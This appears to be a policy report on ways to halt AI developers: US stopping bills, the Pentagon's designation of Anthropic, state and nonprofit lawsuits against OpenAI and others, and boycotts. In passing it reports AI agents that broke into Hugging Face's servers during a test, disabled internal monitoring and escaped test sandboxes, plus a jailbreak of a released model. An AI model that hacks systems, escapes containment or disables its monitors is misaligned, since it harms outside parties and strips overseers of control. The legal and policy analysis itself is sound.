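| Bill | Stopping power | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents | In a House committee |
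| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict work that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | One of its two lead sponsors is rewriting it |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538) | Advanced development would pause until a new department had staff and safety rules; the department could disable dangerous systems | In committee in both houses |

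Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face break-in. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to maintain the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down those systems (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Penalties would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

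Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill might not have applied to that break-in. The bill covers systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents in structured tests. OpenAI's agents were in a test, and at least one of the models was unreleased.

The bill might not have covered the June case either. It covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Fable 5 was three days old, so it had no earnings from the previous year unless regulators counted it as a new version of an older system. A revenue threshold spares small companies, but it also delays oversight of a new model until long after release.

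The FRONTIER Act is broader. It would let the Secretary of Commerce act against the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Internal use would include tests like the one in July, though a break-in that reached five customer datasets might not count as a catastrophic risk. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the bill and may proceed without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte.

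The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes furthest. It would create a department that could order companies to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). The House version generally covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune those systems during the bill's pause on AI development, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026).

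The self-defeat objection is strongest here, because a ban on modification could stop a developer from retraining a released model to close a dangerous gap in its safeguards. The developer might still add a small separate filter, as Anthropic did in June, but some faults lie in the model itself. A pause would need a clear exemption for safety repairs, and someone would have to check that developers were not using it to build stronger models.

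California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to shut them down fully and, when doing so, to consider whether the shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, objecting that it targeted models based on size and cost, regardless of whether people used them in risky settings.

The bill's infrastructure clause addressed the possibility that hospitals or power companies would depend on a dangerous model. But it left the developer to weigh the disruption, and the developer would often have an interest in exaggerating it.

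The November 2026 midterm elections made a federal law more likely, but probably not soon. Democrats won majorities of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House, according to Lau and colleagues. Lieu will join the House Democratic leadership in January, but he wants Congress to pass his bill before then. If it doesn't, the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, and he will have to reintroduce it.

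President Trump opposes binding AI rules and can veto a bill. If every Democrat voted for one, supporters would still need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, sees signs that kill switches might attract majorities that large, though he doubts that stronger rules would. Several Republican senators want AI legislation. In September, one of them, John Kennedy, planned to introduce his own kill-switch bill, but senators did not expect quick progress at the time (Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

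### What stopping laws leave out

These gaps also exist outside the United States. The forty instruments Perez examines come from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Seven have binding requirements about stopping a system, but none fully explains how people should coordinate the stop, what they must preserve or when the system may run again.

The EU AI Act requires that people be able to halt a high-risk system in a safe state, using a "stop" button or something similar. Perez objects that rules like this rarely settle who may stop the system, what counts as a safe state, or who is responsible if nobody acts in time.

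Coordination matters because the same model often runs in several places. Customers could use Fable 5 through Anthropic, Amazon, Google or Microsoft, so an order sent to only one of the cloud companies would have left the others serving it. The logs and the agents' recorded reasoning also need to be preserved, because investigators need them after a system stops. An order to wipe a group of machines may end an attack but destroy the evidence of how it started.

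Rules for restarting are also a safety measure. Without them, a developer doesn't know what repair will satisfy the regulator, and an official can keep a model offline for reasons unrelated to the original danger. The June return happened in stages, after evidence that the new classifier worked. Perez considers this a better approach than most stopping laws take. But Anthropic and the government had to negotiate the return after the order, while millions of customers waited.

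### The case against broad executive power

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the US executive can already withdraw a model almost at will. No statute defines how dangerous a model must be to be withdrawn, officials need not publish their reasons, and the company has no criteria on which to base an appeal. Cato fears that a president could use this power against a model whose answers he considers too "woke", in violation of the company's free-speech rights.

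According to Cato, Emil Michael, vice chair of a White House task force on superintelligence, thinks the government would probably use export controls again against a company that did not "cooperate". Cooperation is a poor measure of danger, because a careful company might resist an unreasonable demand and a careless one might agree to everything officials ask.

Legion has sued over the June order, and Anthropic has fought a different government action in two courts, so Cato overstates the problem when it says that secrecy leaves a company unable to go to court. But the main US export-control statute exempts decisions made under it from the ordinary rules for judicial review of agencies, so a challenge to an export order is harder than most.

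### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The federal action against Anthropic began with a dispute about safeguards. In January 2026 the Department of War asked to use the company's technology for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous weapons, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, and issued the formal decision four days later.

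According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government also banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. The company could still train models and sell them elsewhere, so the ban was not a halt. But it shows how officials may use a broad security power when a developer defies them.

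The department said it had no interest in mass surveillance, which it called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. It did not want a supplier to limit what the military could lawfully do. It had evidence that Claude, Anthropic's model, had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate its terms of use. The department feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation (Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026)).

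That concern is reasonable, because voters can remove the government but not Anthropic's managers, and a company that can restrict military operations has considerable power over public decisions. But the department could have dealt with the problem by buying from another supplier. Forbidding a contractor to use Claude for unrelated work does not make a military operation more reliable.

Anthropic says the government punished it for keeping safeguards and defending them in public. The government had designated the company under two statutes, so two courts heard the dispute, and they reached opposite results.

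In August the California court ruled that one designation was invalid and was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026)). The judge called the government's supporting record "slim" and permanently blocked that designation.

On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the statute in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system, while the statute in the Washington case covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate it. The majority held that the government therefore did not have to show hostile intent, but the dissenting judge thought it did.

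The majority also ruled that the designation was a response to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not to its public statements. It accepted that the department had skipped steps the statute required before a designation, but called this a harmless error. When the same court had earlier refused to suspend the designation, it weighed the harms to each side and described Anthropic's as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" (Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*).

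On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The second designation remains in force for now.

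Seventeen former national security officials from administrations of both parties supported Anthropic's request. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes their complaint that the decision came first and the reasons afterwards. They also warned that companies would stop building in safeguards if any safeguard the department disliked could lead to a designation. The self-defeat objection then applies to the state, since a power meant to protect national security would discourage the precautions that make AI safer.

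The quarrel also raises doubts about the motive for the June order. Officials may have acted out of concern about cyberattacks, but they had already tried to exclude the same company from government work, and they published no findings that could dispel those doubts. Transformer wrote that it was hard to tell whether they wanted safety or to hurt a company they disliked.

### Why a statute is better than no power

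In its June statement, Anthropic supported a government power to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It objected to how officials had acted, and Transformer took much the same view.

The June case supports those who want a statutory power to halt unsafe models. No statute gave officials that power, but they stopped a model anyway with an export rule that forced a distinction between Americans and foreigners. Without a proper power, officials can still interfere with developers by using whatever law is available, with whatever standards that law contains.

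The two supply-chain rulings show that a statute's wording can restrain officials. The courts considered the same dispute, but only the narrower statute protected Anthropic. The Washington ruling also shows that wording may not be enough, because the court let the designation stand although the department had skipped steps the statute required before acting. A stopping law should therefore say that an order lapses if officials miss a required step, and that they may not use export or procurement law to get around the law's requirements.

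Someone also has to set the threshold for issuing an order. Anthropic is drafting a scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack takes and how easily others can find the technique. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on added ability. The scale is a sensible start, but companies that might face an order should not have the final say on when one is justified. A scale for jailbreaks also wouldn't help with agents that escape from a test.

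With such a law in place, the Commerce Department could have spent the weekend of June 13 trying the Amazon technique on Fable 5 and on rival models. If Fable 5 gave an attacker no more help than the rival models did, officials could have ordered a repair within two weeks and left the model on sale. If the technique exposed the abilities of Mythos 5, they could have taken Fable 5 offline at once, kept access for vetted defenders and the staff making the repair, and published as much of their reasoning as was safe. The order might have expired after 30 days unless officials proved their case again at a hearing. An administration that disliked Anthropic could still have exaggerated the danger, but it would have had to put its claims in writing, and a judge could have compared them with the test results.

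## Lawsuits asking a court to stop a developer

A court can order an AI company to stop doing something even if no legislature has passed an AI law. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that the next week Judge Harold Kahn ordered the company to keep the man's account locked until May 6. Since then, four nonprofits and ten states have asked judges for much broader orders. Some of these orders would stop OpenAI, or all five of the largest American developers, from building new models.

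### Public nuisance and unfair competition

A public nuisance is conduct that unreasonably interferes with the health, safety or property of a whole community or a large number of people. Air pollution is the usual example. California judges decide what is unreasonable by weighing the seriousness of the harm against the social value of the conduct.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, argues that the potential harm from OpenAI's tests outweighs the social value of unsafe testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). This framing is shrewd because testing a model for dangerous abilities has great value, but doing it in an insecure sandbox adds little, since OpenAI could have run the same tests in a secure one.

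MS NOW's *Elon Musk's ex Ashley St. Clair is using ancient legal arguments* (2026), an opinion piece about sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok, warns that nuisance law could become "a blunt regulatory instrument" if courts apply it to technology that produces expression. That concern is weaker for the July break-in at Hugging Face, since intruding into someone's computers is much closer to an ordinary interference with property. But states differ in how broadly they apply nuisance law. In 2017, a California appeals court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint they knew was dangerous, while in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court rejected a nuisance claim against the drug company Johnson & Johnson over opioids.

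California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Because the law covers "unlawful" practices, plaintiffs can use it to enforce other laws. For example, LawAI, a legal research group, expects California to use it to enforce a training-data disclosure statute that has no enforcement provision of its own. A practice can also be "unfair" if it offends an established public policy, even if no other statute forbids it.

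Athrappully (2026) reports in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* that the nonprofits rely on three such policies: promoting safe frontier AI, preventing public nuisances and protecting computers from unauthorised access. They also cite a California law that bars developers from arguing in their defence that their AI caused the harm autonomously. That law would matter a great deal in a case like July's, where no human told the agents to attack.

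### Who may sue

An attorney general sues on behalf of the public and does not need to show that the office lost anything. A private plaintiff needs standing, a personal stake that entitles it to sue. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice it is challenging. Voters added that requirement in 2004 to prevent lawsuits by people whom the defendant had not harmed.

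The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the immediate harms of AI, according to National Herald's *AI safety groups sue 5 tech giants, seek halt to development*. In 2023, the California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association that had spent staff time countering a policy of the insurer Aetna. But the spending has to be a response to the defendant's practice, not a cost of the lawsuit itself. The developers will probably reply that these groups campaign about technology anyway. They may also point out that the alleged losses come from existing models, while the order would stop future ones.

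A private plaintiff can bring a public nuisance claim directly only if it suffered a special injury that the general public did not. This may explain why the nonprofits put their nuisance argument inside a claim for unfair competition.

A private suit can fail because the plaintiff lacks standing. In *Hunt v. OpenAI*, an earlier federal case, Tam Hunt sought to keep OpenAI's products out of Hawaii until the company adopted certain safety measures. The US District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the claims in September 2025. Hunt argued that expertise in AI safety created a personal stake, but the court found no standing, according to Midpage's summary of the ruling, *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025). The court let Hunt revise most of the claims, and in October it ordered OpenAI to respond to a renewed request for an injunction (Mealey's *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining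 Order* (2025)).

State courts have their own rules on standing, so the ruling does not bind the judges in San Francisco. It does illustrate the main difficulty for plaintiffs other than the attorneys general, which is that a danger to everyone may give no particular person a right to sue.

### What a plaintiff must show

A temporary restraining order, such as Judge Kahn's, is a short emergency measure that lasts until the judge can consider a preliminary injunction. A preliminary injunction lasts until trial. A court grants a permanent injunction only after the plaintiff has won the case.

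For a preliminary injunction, a California judge considers how likely the plaintiff is to win at trial and which side would suffer more in the meantime. A strong showing on one point can make up for a weaker showing on the other, although a plaintiff with no chance of winning cannot get an injunction. In 1986 the federal judge Richard Posner expressed a similar balance as a formula. A court should grant the injunction if

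*p* × *A* > (1 − *p*) × *B*

where *p* is the chance that the plaintiff will win at trial, *A* is the irreparable harm the plaintiff would suffer without the order, and *B* is the irreparable harm the defendant would suffer with it. California courts do not have to use this formula, but it shows what the nonprofits are up against.

Suppose a freeze until trial would cost the developers an unrecoverable $10 billion, and the nonprofits have a 10% chance of winning. *A* would have to exceed $90 billion to justify the freeze. If the judge counts harm to the whole public, a 1% chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe before trial would be enough, since the expected harm is $100 billion. A 0.1% chance would be too small, but no witness can reliably tell 1% from 0.1%. *A* should also include only the harm that the order would prevent, so it is smaller if rivals would do the same dangerous work anyway.

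The state has two advantages over private plaintiffs. When a public body sues under a statute that provides for injunctions and shows that it will probably win, California courts presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can rebut this by showing that the order would do it grave or irreparable harm. The state also does not have to post a bond, whereas private plaintiffs generally must guarantee the defendant's losses, up to a sum the judge sets, in case the injunction turns out to be wrong. Four nonprofits might be unable to guarantee even a small fraction of what a freeze would cost five of the world's most valuable companies. The bond requirement is fair to the companies' owners, but it makes it very hard for private plaintiffs to obtain a large-scale halt before trial.

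Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, argues that the state's consumer-protection statute sets an easier test than the ordinary one. He says he needs to show only a "clear legal right" to the order, which he can establish by showing he is likely to win (Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*).

To get a permanent injunction, a plaintiff generally has to prove that the wrongful conduct is likely to continue or recur, and that money would not be an adequate remedy. On the second point, the nonprofits allege in their complaint that Anthropic told the Securities and Exchange Commission on November 10 that a catastrophe involving AI might be too large for the entire insurance industry to cover. That admission is good evidence that nobody could compensate the victims, but it offers little evidence of how likely the catastrophe is.

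### The four actions of 2026

All the breaches in the table are allegations. By mid-November no court had ruled on any of them.

| Plaintiff | Defendants | Alleged breach | Order sought | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI) | Unfair business practices, including creating a public nuisance by building systems they cannot control | No developing or deploying systems more capable than each company's best current model | Filed November 12 |
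| California | OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC | Public nuisance through unsafe testing; misleading statements about safety | Monitoring systems and secure test environments; surrender of profits; penalties | Filed November 16 |
| Florida | Five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman | Deceptive practices, negligence and public nuisance, among others | No new models without independent safeguards and approval; no ChatGPT for minors in Florida | Suit filed June 1; motion filed September 28 and pending in mid-November |
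| Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia, each in its own courts | OpenAI | Misleading claims about ChatGPT's safety; harm to children; public nuisance | Changes to ChatGPT; penalties; no self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they share human values | Filed October 14 |

The nonprofits' case relies heavily on statements by the companies' leaders. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that the nonprofits cite Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, and Amodei's 2025 estimate of a 25% chance of disaster. These remarks help to show that the companies knew of the danger, but they are weaker evidence that the next model will cause a disaster.

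California's case is narrower and has more specific facts. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, which bears directly on whether the problem will recur. IBTimes UK notes that the company reported these incidents itself and that they are not 80 confirmed attacks. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its precautions. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he cites the company's October report that agents inside the company had disabled monitoring.

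California wants a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the judge counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). The state could count other violations too, such as individual misleading statements, but the penalties are likely to matter less to OpenAI than the court-ordered changes and the loss of profits.

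The suits by Florida and the eight other states arose mostly from ChatGPT's effects on its users. Uthmeier sued after prosecutors reviewed conversations between ChatGPT and the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University (WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026)). The eight states allege that the chatbot encouraged self-harm and helped people plan violence. Some of them, including Kansas, also mention escaped agents (Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI* quotes the Kansas passage).

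Part of the requested remedy therefore doesn't match the alleged wrong. An injunction should do only what is needed to correct the wrong the plaintiff has proved. If OpenAI misled parents, a judge can order it to correct its advertising or keep children off the service. The judge would need proof of a different danger to forbid the company from developing self-improving models.

### Orders that forbid and orders that require

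Lawyers distinguish prohibitory injunctions, which forbid conduct, from mandatory ones, which require it. A prohibitory injunction can enforce a developer's duty not to do something, but only a mandatory one can directly compel the developer to carry out continuing duties.

Plaintiffs often want both. The woman in the April case asked the court to block her former boyfriend's access to ChatGPT and to make OpenAI ensure that he had not opened new accounts (*Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026)). To meet the second request, OpenAI would have to search for such accounts.

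Judges have already ordered OpenAI to do continuing technical work. In May 2025, in a copyright case, a federal magistrate judge ordered the company to preserve everything ChatGPT produced for its users. The following month, a second judge refused to reconsider the order, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). The order was easy to understand and fairly easy to check, whereas an order to keep a sandbox "secure" would be much harder to supervise. But even a simple order to keep records can harm people outside the case, since this one prevented OpenAI from deleting conversations that users wanted to erase.

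California is mainly asking for a mandatory order, which would require OpenAI to install monitoring systems and secure its test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The self-defeat objection has little force against this request, because taking better care of OpenAI's existing systems would reduce the harm they cause, so *M* − *L*, the extra harm from those systems, would be negative.

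The nonprofits ask only for a prohibition, but the one they propose is fairly safe. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* explains that it would leave existing products on sale. The companies would therefore still have customers to protect and revenue to pay their security staff. The order would also seem to let them retrain a faulty model, as long as it did not become more capable.

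That limit could be hard to apply, because a new model may be better at coding but worse at biology. The judge would also have to decide whether a company's "current" models include those it has not released. If they do, the company could obey the order and still release a dangerous model it had so far kept inside the laboratory. An order with separate limits for training and release would be safer.

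In California, an appeal generally suspends a mandatory injunction, which orders someone to act, but not a prohibitory one, which forbids an action. If a judge ordered OpenAI to stop training and to better protect its weights, an appeal could suspend the security order but leave the training ban in force. A judge could reduce this risk by making the safety work a condition of training instead of a separate order. Florida has requested roughly this kind of order, which would forbid new models until an independent party had approved them. An appeals court might still treat such an order as mandatory if its practical effect was to compel action.

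Disobeying an injunction may also be cheap. The Unfair Competition Law sets a penalty of up to $6,000 for each intentional violation of an injunction and treats each day of a continuing violation separately, so one continuing violation would cost at most about $2.2 million a year. Contempt of court is the more serious threat, because a judge can jail people who knowingly disobey.

### One company or five

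OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri responded to Florida by calling for rules "that apply to the entire AI industry – not just one company" (Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*). He also said California's suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major developer had identified (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

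This defence is weak as a complaint about fairness, because the state may reasonably begin with the company whose agents broke into someone else's servers. It is stronger as a form of the displacement argument, the claim that stopping one developer merely moves its work to rivals.

But OpenAI's statement suggests that its rivals are not much more dangerous. If every major developer has the same problem, the rivals' harm per unit of activity compared with OpenAI's (*r*) may be close to 1. Suppose *r* is 1, the expected harm from OpenAI's new activity (*H*) is 10, and the order raises the harm from existing systems by 0.5. A freeze on OpenAI alone would then backfire only if more than 95% of its new activity moved to rivals. This is only a rough guide, because developers with the same kind of problem may still cause harm at different rates.

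The objection barely applies to what California wants, because a company can secure its sandboxes without stopping training. OpenAI had already paused training of its most capable models when Florida filed its motion, so an order then would have had little immediate effect on rivals. It would mainly have moved the decision about when to resume training from OpenAI to someone outside the company.

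The nonprofits' suit avoids most of the problem by naming five developers. With the same invented figures for each, suppose that 60% of the work would move to rivals if a judge froze one company, and 20% if the judge froze all five. Freezing one would reduce harm as long as the rivals were less than about 1.6 times as dangerous. Freezing all five would reduce harm as long as the remaining rivals were less than (1 − 0.05)/0.2 = 4.75 times as dangerous.

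Amazon and Microsoft also train models but are not defendants, so engineers at a frozen company could go to work for them. The proposed freeze would also hold each company at its current level, so whichever company was ahead on the day of the order would stay ahead of the other four. A common ceiling would be fairer and would remove the incentive to finish a powerful model just before the judge rules.

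### Developers outside the court's reach

A court cannot issue orders to a company unless it has jurisdiction over that company, as OpenAI argued when it opposed a restraining order in another case. A court might have jurisdiction over a Chinese developer for the business it does in California, but it could hardly stop the developer from training models in China. California cannot inspect the data centre, and Californians could still download models whose weights the developer had published.

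A freeze on the five American companies would therefore leave foreign developers free to catch up while it lasted. The nonprofits want the freeze to last until the technology is under control, and neither they nor the companies can say when that will be. A judge could instead require a review of the freeze every six months, with evidence about both foreign progress and the defendants' safeguards.

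Companies may also object to one state controlling work in others. In a challenge to Colorado's AI law, xAI argues that the US Constitution prohibits states from regulating commerce outside their borders (JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*). That argument has been harder to make since 2023, when the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law on pork from pigs raised mostly in other states. California also has an obvious connection to a company based in San Francisco. Florida's position is weaker because the statute it relies on provides for injunctions "effective throughout the state". Tom's Hardware doubts that a Florida order would have force outside the state.

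### Judges as the public's agents

Court proceedings are much more open than the secret order against Fable 5. The two sides exchange evidence, the judge gives reasons, and the loser can appeal. Bonta's office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about the attacks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. A lawsuit lets the state demand documents and question staff under oath, which METR's investigators of the July incident could not do. A judge may seal trade secrets but can still read them before deciding.

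Using disclosures in this way may discourage executives from making them. Bonta's figure of 80 incidents came from OpenAI, and Uthmeier argues that Altman's public calls for a slowdown amount to endorsing the injunction (Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*). His motion also quotes Paul Christiano, a new member of OpenAI's board, who sees "a meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon. A court should hear a director's warning about his own company because it is important evidence. But judges have the same reason as regulators to encourage disclosure by going easier on companies that report promptly.

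Courts are also slow. Florida's motion was still pending more than six weeks after Uthmeier filed it, while the July attack took about three days. OpenAI had earlier delayed the case by trying to move it to federal court, until Judge Aileen Cannon sent it back. Judge Kahn could act quickly in April because the request concerned one account that OpenAI had already suspended. So a court is better suited to dealing with repeated failures than with an attack in progress.

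Few judges know how to test a model or secure a cluster of machines. They can appoint independent experts, but an expert needs a standard to apply. Florida's request leaves open who would approve new models and on what grounds. The eight states' condition is harder still to apply. There is no agreed method for ensuring that a model shares human values, so in practice the condition might prohibit self-improving models altogether.

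The democratic objection is most serious for the nonprofits' suit. OpenAI argued in the Hawaii case that regulating AI is a "political question" for Congress and the president (Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*). In California, SB 1047 would have let the attorney general sue developers that failed to take reasonable care, and seek an injunction against further use of a harmful model, but the governor vetoed it (The Argument's *We need to be able to sue AI companies*). It would be odd if four private groups could now use a general business statute to obtain a broader halt.

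Still, elected legislators wrote that statute broadly so that courts could deal with new kinds of misconduct, and the veto did not repeal it. A judge who orders OpenAI to stop breaking into other people's computers is applying existing law, but one who freezes the American AI industry is deciding how much risk the country should accept in return for better medicine, cheaper software and a lead over China. Public opinion doesn't settle how much risk to accept either. The Argument's poll found that 79% of voters would hold companies liable for harmful chatbot advice, but people can support compensation without wanting a freeze.

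Bonta has a better claim to act for the public because he holds elected office. His state also had a financial reason not to sue. The Los Angeles Times reports that AI investment, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, helped turn California's budget deficit into a surplus. He is therefore less likely to have exaggerated the danger for the state's gain, but California could be tempted to accept a weak settlement.

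### The suits' chances

*Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* (Kang, 2026) reports doubts among lawyers about suing to prevent a disaster. The nonprofits' lawyer, Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, disagrees. In Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, he calls it "patently illegal" for a company to develop products it knows are unsafe, though he is speaking for his clients.

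The nonprofits have the hardest case because they must establish standing, persuade a judge to act on a forecast, and probably post a large bond if they want a freeze before trial. California has the best chance of winning at least part of what it wants because it has clear standing, OpenAI admits the break-in, and the remedy California seeks is aimed at the faults that led to the break-in. Florida and the eight other states may well win orders protecting children, but their proposed limits on new models fit their main allegations poorly.

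California and OpenAI could also settle. Parties that settle such cases often ask the judge to turn their agreement into a court order. If that order included the safety promises OpenAI made after July, OpenAI would need the court's permission to change them.

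## Withdrawing support as users, staff, investors or protesters

People can stop buying from a developer, resign from it or decline its shares without having standing to sue or persuading a judge. Nobody owes a company business, labour or investment beyond what they have promised by contract, so a company that has been misjudged loses only support it was never entitled to.

The right to withdraw support has some limits. An engineer who walks out during a security emergency may leave other people exposed to harm, even if her contract allows it. Someone who spreads false claims to persuade others to leave commits a separate wrong against the company.

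### When refusal becomes coercion

The philosopher Robert Nozick, in his essay *Coercion* (1969), distinguished threats from offers by whether a proposal would leave someone worse off than the normal or morally expected course of events. By that standard, a customer who says she will leave unless Larkfield secures its model weights isn't coercing the company, because it has no claim to her subscription next year.

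Withdrawing support is different when a few suppliers control something the developer cannot get elsewhere. Suppose the only makers of suitable chips agree not to sell to Larkfield. Each only declines a sale, but together they stop its training as effectively as a regulator could, and Larkfield has nobody to appeal to. They have imposed a halt, so they should have to meet the six conditions for one.

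US law also distinguishes political boycotts from boycotts for commercial gain. In 1982 the Supreme Court protected a boycott of white merchants by Black residents of a Mississippi county as political expression. In 1990 it refused to protect lawyers who had jointly turned down court appointments to win higher fees. Ordinary users who boycott a developer over safety resemble the first group, but chip and cloud companies have commercial interests at stake, and some build competing models.

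The companies best placed to deny Anthropic chips or hosting also have a financial reason not to. Nvidia, Google and Advanced Micro Devices all bought Anthropic shares in a private sale in November 2026, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Anthropic's Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*, and would lose money if Anthropic stopped.

Denying a developer cloud hosting is riskier than denying it new chips. Withholding chips limits only future work, but a cloud company that closes Larkfield's account also cuts off the hospitals that use Larkfield's models and forces Larkfield to move its model weights in a hurry.

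### Users

Users can withhold their money and the conversations that some developers train on. One person's cancellation hardly affects a large developer. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, according to NPR's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). If a million people cancelled a $20 monthly subscription, the company would lose $240 million a year, or about 0.7% of its revenue at that rate. Large business customers have more influence because they can negotiate. A bank, for example, could refuse to renew its contract unless the developer agreed to report safety incidents to it promptly.

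The QuitGPT campaign, which began early in 2026, asked people to cancel ChatGPT over OpenAI's politics rather than its safety record. It grew at the end of February, when OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon just after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. The market-research firm Sensor Tower estimated that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% from one day to the next, while downloads of Claude rose by about half. These figures sound more dramatic than they are, since they cover only a single day's change and people can delete an app without cancelling a subscription.

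Within days OpenAI said it would amend the agreement to rule out domestic surveillance of Americans. The boycotters were not solely responsible, because many other people also criticized OpenAI. Still, the episode shows that a boycott can move business to a rival, as when people switched to Claude, which reduces danger only if the rival is safer. It can also help pressure a developer to change what it has agreed to do, without any work moving to a rival.

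A boycott over safety therefore works best with a specific demand that the company can meet. If Larkfield's customers say they will stay provided it fixes the fault in its access controls by March, and it does, their business does not move to a competitor. A customer who leaves without explanation does not tell Larkfield what to fix. Customers can also press a company to weaken its safeguards, as the Pentagon did when it stopped buying from Anthropic over safeguards that the company refused to drop.

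### Staff

Employees can withhold skills that are hard to replace. The 1,134 people who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the open letter of July 2026, kept working but asked the government for a way to slow every developer down. They warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than researchers' ability to understand or control them, according to NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail*.

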